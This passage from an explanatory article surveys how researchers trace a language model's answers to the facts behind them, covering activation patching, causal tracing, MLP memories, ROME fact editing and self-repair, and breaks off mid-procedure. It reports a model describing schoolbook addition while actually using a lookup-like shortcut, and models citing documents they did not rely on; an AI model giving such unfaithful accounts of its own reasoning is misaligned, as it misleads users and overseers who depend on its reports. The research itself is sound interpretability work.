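# Tracing a language model's answers to the facts it relied on

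## What does it mean to trace an answer to a fact?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, from which it learns many facts. Users can also give it information along with a question, such as a contract, a patient's notes or a page of search results. Tracing an answer to a fact means finding out which of this information caused the model to answer as it did. The model keeps no record of which information it used, so researchers rely on indirect methods. They intervene on the model's internal computation, test the reasoning it writes, search its training data or check its citations.

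Suppose a patient on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a model whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and the model tells her not to. Warfarin works against vitamin K, which the body needs for clotting. Ibuprofen is one of the painkillers called NSAIDs, which make it harder for platelets to clump, damage the lining of the gut and make patients more sensitive to warfarin, as the Swedish register study *Adherence to Guidelines for Avoiding Drug Interactions Associated with Warfarin* explains. According to *Shared Decision-Making for Drug-Drug Interactions*, the risk of gastrointestinal bleeding is nearly double when a patient adds an NSAID to warfarin. The model's advice is therefore right, but we can't tell from that how the model reached it.

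### Inside the model

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts, attention and an MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions in the text. In the patient's question, it can carry information from the word "warfarin" to the end of the question, where the model starts its answer. The MLP transforms the information collected at each position separately. Researchers often link MLPs to the retrieval of facts. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes one interpretation, in which an MLP resembles a lookup memory. Some of its weights detect patterns in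 the vector, and others hold what to add when a pattern is found.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to a running total, and this total, at each position, is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stripped to words, a layer does this:

*vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output*

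The MLP takes as input the vector after attention has added to it. After the final layer, the model converts the last position's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Each attention and MLP part adds its output to the token's vector, so the final vector is the original plus all of those outputs. An analyst can therefore calculate how much each part directly pushed the model towards "no". But what a late layer adds depends on what earlier layers added, so a part with a tiny direct contribution may have caused a large one in a later layer. Barez and colleagues also warn that an analysis can correctly identify an MLP that retrieves a fact and still miss other parts that contributed to the same behaviour.

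Each layer's computation depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During training, the model predicts the next token of a real text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token, then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. A drug leaflet, a nursing forum and a pharmacology textbook may all shift the weights towards producing the same warning. The finished model contains the accumulated result of these shifts, with no labels identifying their sources. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes models as "often oblivious to the source(s)" of what they have learned, and points out that standard training does not provide for attribution.

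Facts held in the weights are parametric knowledge. Facts in the prompt, including documents fetched by a search tool, are contextual knowledge. When both are available, an observer can't assume which one the model used. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in training. The reverse also happens. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which six models disregarded their trained answer in over 60% of cases when a passage preceded the question, whether or not the passage was relevant. The presence of a page about warfarin in the prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model used that page.

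### Four routes to one answer

The model could have reached its advice to the patient in at least four ways. It could have combined two facts, that warfarin reduces clotting and that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. It could have recalled a memorised warning against taking the two drugs together, without using either fact. It could have copied a warning from a retrieved page. Or it could have guessed, because ibuprofen resembles aspirin and texts about aspirin and warfarin tend to contain warnings.

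The patient reads the same sentence in all four cases, but the way the model produced it affects how well it answers the next question. A model that combines the two facts has a fair chance of being right about a new painkiller that no training text mentioned alongside warfarin, whereas a memorised pairing doesn't help there. A copied answer is as accurate as the page it came from, and guessing fails when two drugs look alike but behave differently.

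*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) studies this ambiguity in simpler sentences. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored Lindgren's birthplace, or may only have learned that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to come from Sweden. The paper re-examines 1,209 correct completions that earlier researchers had used to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The model had probably relied on a shortcut like this in 510 of them, and 365 concerned facts too obscure for it to have plausibly memorised.

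They then built separate sets of examples for exact recall, shortcuts, unconfident guesses and ordinary text with no fact to complete, and measured which internal states mattered for each prediction. Using only those measurements, a small classifier picked the right category 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. So different ways of reaching an answer produce measurable differences inside the model, even when the outputs look the same. This evidence is limited because the three models were small and are now old, and because the category labels were themselves inferred from signs such as whether the model gave the same answer to reworded questions and how many people had viewed the relevant Wikipedia page.

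### Four questions in one

"Where did this answer come from?" can mean several things, and researchers have developed largely separate methods for each:

- Which internal computation produced the answer? For the patient's question, this asks whether the layers looked up two facts and joined them, or retrieved one ready-made warning.
- Which written steps mattered? Many models write out reasoning before they answer, known as a chain of thought. A line such as "ibuprofen irritates the stomach" may have shaped the conclusion or may be decoration.
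- Which training documents taught the model the fact?
- Which supplied text did the model use, if it had any?

Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. Someone could locate the exact MLP that retrieves the warning without learning which leaflet or forum post it came from. Even after identifying the leaflet, they might not know whether the model recalled its warning this time or worked out the answer afresh.

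### Influence and support

People also use "source" for two different relations between a document and an answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) traces the confusion to two research communities that each adopted the word "attribution" for what they study.

Support is a relation between a text and a claim. A document supports the claim that warfarin patients should avoid ibuprofen if it states the claim or if the claim follows from it. The same documents would support the claim if a different model or a pharmacist had made it.

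Influence concerns cause. A training document has influence on an answer to the extent that the output would change if developers had trained the model without it, or had given it less weight. One common measure uses the loss, a number that falls as the model gives the answer a higher probability:

*influence of a document = loss on the answer without the document − loss on the answer with it*

Worledge and colleagues object that a change in loss may have nothing to do with meaning, and propose comparing the two models' answers instead. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a document changes the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometres", the document counts as influential, because the new answer no longer supports the old one. A change to "3,475,000 meters" doesn't count, because the meaning is the same. With either measure, retraining a large model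 once for every document is infeasible, so researchers estimate the effect with shortcuts such as influence functions.

We can also ask whether a model used a page in its prompt. A tester can check this easily by deleting the page, asking the question again, and comparing the two answers.

A document can support an answer without having influenced it. Suppose a model warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin, and a hospital publishes a page with the same warning a month after the model's training ends. If nobody puts the page in the prompt, it fully supports the answer but cannot have caused it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a less obvious case, in which a model already has the answer from training and then cites a retrieved document that agrees with it. A reader who checks the citation may wrongly conclude that the answer came from that document.

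A document can also influence an answer without supporting it. For example, an article about aspirin and warfarin may have led the model to warn about the whole family of painkillers, including ibuprofen, which the article never mentions. Removing the article from the training data might change the model's answer about ibuprofen, but nobody could cite the article as support for that answer. Worledge and colleagues note that methods for measuring influence sometimes flag training documents whose content is irrelevant to the question.

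Which relation matters depends on who is asking. A doctor deciding whether to follow a model's advice needs to know whether there is support for it. A developer trying to find out why the model gives bad advice needs to know which documents influenced it, because a document that contradicts the advice doesn't explain the error.

### The counterfactual test

A fact influenced an answer if the answer would have changed had the fact been absent or different. This idea is old in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes David Lewis's 1973 version, in which one event causally depends on another if it would not have happened without it. Lewis later extended this to chance events, where it is enough that the event would have been much less likely without the other. The later version fits language models better because they compute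 a probability for each possible next token.

The test applies to all four questions. Researchers can replace an internal value with one from a different run (activation patching), delete or alter a written step, estimate the effect of dropping a training document, or remove a page from the prompt. The test has a well-known weakness when two causes would each have been enough. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. It would still have shattered without Suzy's rock, or without Billy's, so by this test neither rock broke it.

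An answer can have two sources, each sufficient to produce it, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose the model has memorised the warning about warfarin and ibuprofen and also has a leaflet in its prompt that contains it. If we remove the leaflet, the model answers from memory, and if we erase the memory but keep the leaflet, it answers from the leaflet. Either test alone would suggest that the model did not rely on the source we removed. The problem is worse for training data, because any common medical warning appears in so many documents that removing one has little effect.

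Preemption is a closely related case, in which one cause produces the effect and another would have produced it if the first had not. In a standard example, two assassins take aim, and the second holds back when she sees the first fire. If the first had not fired, the second would have, and the victim would still have died. Something similar happens inside language models. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points to "backup" attention components that take over when researchers disable the ones that normally do a job.

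The obvious remedy is to remove sources in combination. If the answer survives when either the leaflet or the memory is removed, but not when both are, then either one was enough to produce it. But the number of combinations roughly doubles with every source added, and ten retrieved pages give 1,023. Mueller suggests searching greedily through sets of components rather than trying them all, and also inserting something where it was absent to see whether the behaviour appears. Insertion helps, but it shows only that something could have produced the answer, not that it did.

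It is unclear how often this spoils a result. Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated strictly simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Contributions inside a network usually add up, so removing one tends to have a measurable effect even when the answer stays the same. Suppose the model gave "no" a probability of 99% with the leaflet and 93% without it. The leaflet affected the model, even though the patient would have read the same reply. This is a good reason to measure probabilities as well as compare answers. However, researchers typically ignore effects below some cut-off, so they can still miss small shared contributions.

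Removing a fact and changing it are different tests. If a tester rewrites the leaflet to say that the two drugs are safe together and the model now says yes, the model evidently follows the leaflet when it contradicts what training taught. That doesn't show that the model needed the leaflet for its original answer, which it might have given without one. The result also depends on how well the leaflet is rewritten. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, crudely swapping one name for another can make a passage look implausible, while models given fluent false passages followed them 96% of the time in an experiment by Xie and colleagues.

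### True, plausible and faithful

Suppose the patient asks why, and the model replies that warfarin reduces clotting while ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. The advice is correct, and a pharmacist would accept the explanation. But if the model had recalled a single memorised pairing of the two drugs, the explanation misdescribes how it produced the answer.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones, and most later work has adopted this distinction. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led the model to its answer. An explanation can be either one without the other, and neither depends on whether the answer is true. The explanation "Ibuprofen looks like aspirin, and warnings tend to follow aspirin" would not convince a pharmacist, but it would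 be faithful if the model had guessed on that basis. If a model wrongly ruled out a harmless drug because of its name and said so, its explanation would be faithful even though its answer was false.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found that the model used ordinary addition in parallel with something like a lookup table, which had an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues count an explanation as faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined. The model's account fails this standard because it leaves out the lookup table.

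In the arithmetic case, the researchers could check the explanation against the model's internals. Usually they can't, and faithfulness is then much harder to judge than truth or plausibility. A pharmacist can check the advice, and a panel of readers can rate how convincing the explanation sounds, but nobody can directly observe the model's decision process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore treats every test of faithfulness as a proxy with its own assumptions. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests that look only at a model's outputs measure whether the model is consistent with itself, which it could be even while describing a process that never took place.

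## How does a language model recall one stored fact?

Most research on how models recall facts concerns the simplest case, in which a model completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" using only knowledge stored in its parameters. Researchers divide such a fact into a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (the city it is in) and an object (Seattle).

### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers copy an internal value from one run of a model into another run and see whether the answer changes. Suppose we want to know where a model carries the information it needs to complete "The capital of France is".

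1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and save the residual stream vector at every position and layer. The model answers "Paris".
2. Run it on "The capital of Poland is". The model answers "Warsaw".
3. Run the Poland sentence again, but at one position and one layer, overwrite the vector with the one saved from the France run. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Compare the probabilities of "Paris" and "Warsaw" with those from step 2.
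5. Repeat for other positions and layers.

Some results are certain in advance. Overwriting the vector for "Poland" before the first layer amounts to changing the word, so the model will answer "Paris". Overwriting the last position's vector after the final layer also gives "Paris", because the model's prediction is computed from that vector. The informative results lie in between. If a patch at "Poland" changes the answer at layer 10 but not at layer 25, the model must have moved the information that determines the answer to a later position between those layers.

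A patch can only reveal information that differs between the two runs. Both sentences here need a capital city as the answer, so this experiment can't show where the model represents that requirement. To find out where, we would have to change "capital" to, say, "currency" in one of the sentences.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of patching called causal tracing, which damages the subject instead of swapping it for another. It needs three runs:

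- In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and gives "Seattle" some probability.
- In the corrupted run, researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
- In the restored run, the noise stays, but researchers set one internal vector back to its value from the clean run.

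If the probability recovers, the restored vector carried information that mattered for the answer. Two differences measure this:

*total effect = probability in the clean run − probability in the corrupted run*

*indirect effect = probability in the restored run − probability in the corrupted run*

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 40% in the restored run. The total effect is 50 percentage points and the indirect effect is 30, so restoring this one vector recovered three fifths of the probability lost to the noise.

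Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, completes correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring vectors at the end of the sentence in the last layers raised this probability a great deal, as expected. Surprisingly, restoring vectors at the last token of the subject in the middle layers also raised it. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15, had an average indirect effect of 8.7 percentage points according to the paper's main text, although a figure in its appendix implies 6.5.

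They then restored only what the MLPs had added at that place, or only what attention had added. The MLPs had an effect of up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. To get effects of this size, they had to restore ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring the output of one MLP did almost nothing. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject when the model processes its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence. Their results concern which computations matter for an answer, but later work found that these are often not the best places to edit the fact.

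### MLPs as memories

The idea that MLPs store facts is older than causal tracing. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that an MLP has almost the same formula as a key-value memory, a store that returns a value when an input matches its key:

*MLP output = f(x · Kᵀ) · V*

Here *x* is the vector that enters the MLP, and *K* and *V* are tables of weights with one row for each memory. The model multiplies *x* by each row of *K*, called a key, which gives a high number if *x* contains the pattern that the key detects. The function *f* turns negative numbers into zero. The MLP then multiplies each row of *V*, called a value, by the corresponding number and outputs the sum.

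To find out what the keys detect, the researchers sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were often in the wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers tended to respond to topics such as television shows.

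The evidence about values was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-scoring word matched the word that came next in its key's strongest example up to 3.5% of the time, which is rare but far above chance (0.0004%). A typical input also activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-scoring word differed from that of every individual memory. An MLP therefore usually combines many memories rather than retrieving a fact from just one.

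Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, nevertheless tried to find the entries behind particular facts. A neuron here is one of the numbers that *f* produces, one for each key. They gave BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___." They raised each neuron from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded at each step. They kept the neurons that scored highly for most rewordings of the same fact and called them knowledge neurons.

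This left about four neurons per fact, out of nearly 37,000. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for being highly active had almost no effect. The number of neurons per fact is small partly because the researchers adjusted a cut-off until the average fell between two and five. A 29% drop also leaves most of the probability in place, so these neurons only partly account for the answer.

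### Three stages of recall

These studies looked for where a model stores facts but did not explain how it gets from a subject with many known properties to the one property that completes the sentence. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) proposed a three-stage answer that became the standard account. They studied GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J on sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct completion is "Apple". Their main tool was knockout, in which researchers block part of the computation and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

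The account begins with enrichment, in which early MLPs add many facts about the subject to the vector at its last token. This happens before the model processes the words that specify which fact is needed. Geva and colleagues translated this vector into a ranked list of words. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". By the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

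Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the last position. Blocking the last position from reading the relation reduced the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking it from reading the subject reduced the probability by up to 60%, but only in later layers, which suggests that information about the relation arrives first.

Finally, attention uses the relation to extract the right fact from the enriched subject. In 68% of the sentences, what attention added at the last position ranked the model's eventual answer first in at least one layer, compared with 31% for the MLPs. The subject's vector had ranked that answer only about 1,000th on average, so attention was selecting the fact and not just copying the vector's top-ranked words.

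The account doesn't fit every sentence or model. Almost a third of the sentences showed no such extraction by attention, and translating a vector from the middle of the network into words is only approximate. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLPs matter most for facts in GPT-type models, but attention matters more in the Qwen family. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found that enrichment in two more recent models takes several layers, often not adjacent, and that about 80% of facts have an alternative set of layers that also works.

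### Many weak signals

The standard account ends with attention picking out the correct fact. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that the parts of a model involved in this are often much less precise. Attention consists of many units called heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the residual stream. The researchers calculated how much each head and MLP directly raised the score of every possible next word in Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four kinds of contribution to "Italy":

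- Subject heads read "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads read "country" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs at the last position also raise the scores of many countries.

Most of these parts couldn't answer the question alone. "Italy" scores highest because it is a country and is associated with the Colosseum, so every kind of part adds to its score, whereas only some kinds add to the scores of "Rome" and "Spain".

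Chughtai and colleagues illustrate this with a model that classifies whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 point if the number is even, another adds 1 point if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The number 12 scores 0.5, so the model outputs yes. It outputs no for 8 and 9, which score −0.5, and for 7, which scores −1.5. The total gives the right answer even though neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6.

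Because the model adds up rough signals, it can also raise the scores of irrelevant answers. For example, after "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head that extracts sports raises the score of "basketball". The error is harmless because the relation heads don't raise that score too.

Relation heads make tracing harder because they would raise the score of "Italy" even in a model that had never learned where the Colosseum is. Part of a correct answer's score therefore comes from a general preference for plausible answers, and only the rest depends on the particular fact. The size of the general part may differ for other sentences and models, since the experiments used a small, hand-written set of sentences, and preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

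### Facts that depend on a date

All of the studies above assume that a subject and a relation have one right answer, but many facts aren't like this. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should end with Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020, so a model that has learned both facts must choose between them.

In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) examined how four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters make this choice. They used sentences that begin with a year, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", and kept only cases where the model answered correctly for at least two different years whose answers differ. They found that the year affects the answer by two routes.

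One route runs through the subject, here the player's name. In the early to middle layers, information about the year moves into the tokens of the name, and the vector at the end of the name comes to raise the score of the player's club for that year. Activation patching shows this effect. Copying that vector from the 2010 run into the 2020 run raised the score of Real Madrid, lowered the score of Juventus, and hardly changed the scores of the player's clubs in other years. A general signal for "2010", estimated from other people's names, produced at most about a quarter of the effect, so the vector carries more than the year.

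In the other route, information about the year bypasses the subject and goes directly to the last position, from the middle layers onward. MLPs in the upper layers then convert it into a higher score for one club. Copying only this signal from one run to the other restored 37% to 49% of the difference in scores between the two answers, but almost none of it when the researchers froze those MLPs.

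Niwa and colleagues tested how the routes combine by letting each model read the year by one route, by both or by neither. In three of the four models, the gains from the separate routes added up to within 5% of the gain from having both, and in the fourth they fell 7% short. In 73% to 82% of cases where either route helped, each helped on its own. The route through the subject supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain for questions about what office someone held, but only 20% to 46% for questions about sports teams.

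This is the same additive pattern that Chughtai and colleagues found, but in newer models and on a harder task. However, the study's design favours the route through the subject. A token can't attend to later tokens, so the name's representation can't include a year that comes later in the sentence. The study also didn't test other conditions, such as place, which many medical and legal facts depend on.

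### Storing facts as geometry

In the memory account, the MLP's weights hold the facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, showed that a model can also work the other way round. The vector for each subject already contains all its facts, added together, and the MLP only picks out the one the sentence asks for:

*vector for a person ≈ birthplace part + occupation part + language part + …*

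They proved that a one-layer transformer can store every fact this way if the length of its vectors is proportional to *R* log *N*, where *N* is the number of subjects and *R* the number of relations. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds only a fixed amount to the length needed. The transformer still needs at least as many weights in total as a memory does, because every subject needs its own vector, but the facts are stored in those vectors and not in the MLP.

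They then trained small models on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether ordinary training finds this solution. In the most telling test, they froze a trained MLP, invented entirely new facts, and gave each subject a new vector built from its new facts. The frozen MLP correctly answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts. It couldn't have done this by memorizing the old ones, so it must have learned a general method of selection.

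The models' errors also fit the theory. When the vectors were too short to hold everything, 78% to 84% of errors were cases where the model gave a fact about the right subject but for the wrong relation, such as a person's place of death instead of their birthplace. By chance this would happen 0.37% of the time.

The evidence from real language models is more limited. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a simple linear calculation on the subject's vector often recovers facts about the subject, and works best 50% to 80% of the way through the network. This fits the idea that earlier layers enrich the subject's vector, but it shows only that the vector contains the information, not that the model uses it in this way. If real models work like this to some extent, an MLP that matters in causal tracing may be selecting a fact that another part of the model supplied.

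### Recall, shortcut or guess

Most of these studies chose their sentences by one criterion, that the model completed them correctly. They then assumed that it had recalled a fact. Saynova and colleagues, whose re-examination of such sentences found many probable shortcuts, also tested what this assumption does to the results. Their method, called PRISM, sorts a model's completions with three checks:

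- Is the completion a fact at all? After "was born in", a place name counts and "the" doesn't.
- Is the model confident? An answer counts as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the sentence, and as a guess if it appears for only one.
- Could the model have used a shortcut? The examples of shortcuts involve invented people, about whom there is nothing to recall. The examples of exact recall are correct answers about well-known subjects, for which the researchers' filters detected no cue in the name or the wording.

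They then ran causal tracing and attention knockout on each group separately. The results for GPT-2 XL differed sharply:

| What the model is doing | Example | Where restoring MLP outputs matters most | Drop in probability when the last position can't read the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" Singapore | Middle layers, last token of the subject | 80% |
| Shortcut | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" Japan (invented person) | No decisive place | None |
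| Guess | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" Russia (in fact Berlin) | Late layers, last token of the sentence | 40% |
| Ordinary text | "Nara also enjoyed success in" the | Late layers, last token of the sentence | 7% |

Only exact recall produced the pattern that Meng and colleagues had described. This supports their view that middle-layer MLPs have a special role in recalling facts, because the pattern is absent when there is no fact to recall.

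But Saynova and colleagues also traced a mixture of 330 cases of exact recall, 340 shortcuts and 330 guesses. The average again showed the recall pattern, although 67% of the cases were shortcuts or guesses. For example, if restoring the middle-layer MLPs has an effect of 30 points in a third of cases and 3 points in the rest, the average is 12 points, which still looks like a clear peak. A researcher who saw only the average could conclude that the model generally recalls facts, when it did so in a minority of cases.

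Tracing a single answer avoids the averaging but has another problem. For example, in "Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden", adding noise to the name hides both who the person is and the fact that the name sounds Swedish. The probability of "Sweden" should fall whichever of the two the model relied on, and restoring a clean vector can bring back either kind of information. If the probability recovers, we know that the vector mattered, but not which information the model took from it.

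The location of the effect gives a further clue, but an unreliable one for individual answers. Meng and colleagues published a trace of what they described as a typical low-confidence case. No group of MLPs at the subject's name was decisive, and the model seemed to rely on the word "performing" to guess that a person played the piano. Saynova and colleagues trained a classifier on such measurements, but it misclassified about a quarter of cases. The results also changed depending on whether they chose completions with high or low probabilities.

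A correct answer with a clear trace therefore doesn't establish recall, so it helps to test for shortcuts separately. Suppose a model warns a patient on warfarin against ibuprofen. We could reword the question several times, then replace "ibuprofen" with an invented name such as "velaprofen". If the model gives the same confident warning, it has a shortcut based on the ending of the name. This wouldn't prove that the model used the shortcut for ibuprofen, because it may also have learned the real warning, and both could have raised that answer's score.

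## Is a fact stored in one identifiable place?

Meng and colleagues proposed, based on their causal tracing results, that a language model stores facts in the same middle-layer MLPs that retrieve them. If each fact were stored in one such place, tracing an answer to it would be fairly simple. We could find the MLP that holds the fact and check whether it contributed to the answer.

### Rewriting a fact

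Meng and colleagues tested their idea in 2022 by trying to overwrite facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the weights of a single MLP so that, for example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris".

ROME changes only the second of the MLP's two tables of weights, *W*, which turns the activations produced by the first into the output. It treats the activations at the last token of the subject as a key, *k*, and adjusts *W* so that this key returns a new output, *v*:

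*new W = W + (v − Wk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)*

*Wk* is what the MLP returned before the edit, so *v − Wk* is the correction required. The rest of the formula measures how closely an input resembles *k*, using a table *C* that summarises which activations occur together in Wikipedia text. For the Space Needle the resemblance is 1, so the MLP now returns exactly *v*. For a subject with a resemblance of 0.02, the output shifts by only 2% of the correction, so the edit should leave most other facts intact.

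ROME gets *k* by averaging the activations over 50 short random texts that each end with the subject's name. To get *v*, it searches for an output that makes the model predict "Paris" but hardly changes how the model continues "The Space Needle is a".

Meng and colleagues made 7,500 false edits to GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the sentence. For similar subjects that the edit shouldn't affect, the true answer had the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. For example, after they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it didn't write that the physicist Robert Millikan worked in medicine.

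Edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, the same place causal tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that the model stores facts there. But an edit worked in only one direction. Changing what the model writes after "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change what it writes after "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so even a simple fact seems to need at least two entries.

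### Editing where the fact isn't

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing and editing agree for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and edited each one at several of the model's 28 layers. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best at the layer that tracing identifies.

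A strong tracing effect at a layer did not generally make a fact easier to edit there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with a strong tracing effect were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

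Part of the reason may be that ROME succeeds at almost every layer, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. Its average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. However, they also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at others, and sum this up as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Causal tracing may still correctly show which vectors carry a fact in a particular run, but a successful edit doesn't confirm that the model stored the fact in the weights researchers changed.

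Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with truthfulness, a much broader property than a single fact. Earlier researchers had identified 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model, that seemed to control whether it answered truthfully. Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit to these heads, and it worked about as well as adjusting the whole model. When they did the same with 16 random heads, the edit often worked just as well.

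### Self-repair

Researchers can also look for a fact by removing part of a model and checking whether its answer gets worse. The results can be misleading because other parts often compensate for the missing one, an effect researchers call self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when one attention layer is disabled in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completes factual sentences. They disabled the layer by replacing its output with its output from unrelated sentences, and measured every layer's direct effect on the original answer's score before and after. When they disabled attention in layer 18, for example, attention in layer 20 raised the score more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. Compensation was strongest when they disabled middle layers, where these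 two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. So if a layer directly adds 10 points to an answer's score, removing it might lower the score by only 3.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. They measure it as:

*self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct contribution*

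If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If a second head contributes 0.3 and nothing compensates for its loss, removing it lowers the score by the full 0.3. A removal test would therefore rank the second head above the first, although it contributed less in the normal run.

Multiplying every result by a constant wouldn't correct for self-repair, because the amount varies widely from one word to the next. Sometimes the score even rises when a head is removed. Self-repair can also happen without a second copy of the fact. Before computing the final scores, a model rescales its vector to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

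### Several paths to one fact

Hochman and colleagues looked directly for alternative routes. They used two operations, called lock and isolate, to test which layers have to process a subject's name before the model can answer. In their example, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

Lock finds the layer after which the model can stop processing the vectors for "Angela Merkel". It copies the vectors from a chosen layer into all later layers, so they stay fixed while the model processes the rest of the sentence as usual. Locking them too early makes the model produce a word such as "The". In the example, layer 9 is the earliest layer at which locking them still gives "German".

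Isolate finds out which layers before that point are needed. It borrows vectors from a second sentence, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which the model completes with "English":

1. Choose some layers to test, such as 4 and 8.
2. Feed the initial vectors for "Angela Merkel" straight into layer 4, and the output of layer 4 straight into layer 8.
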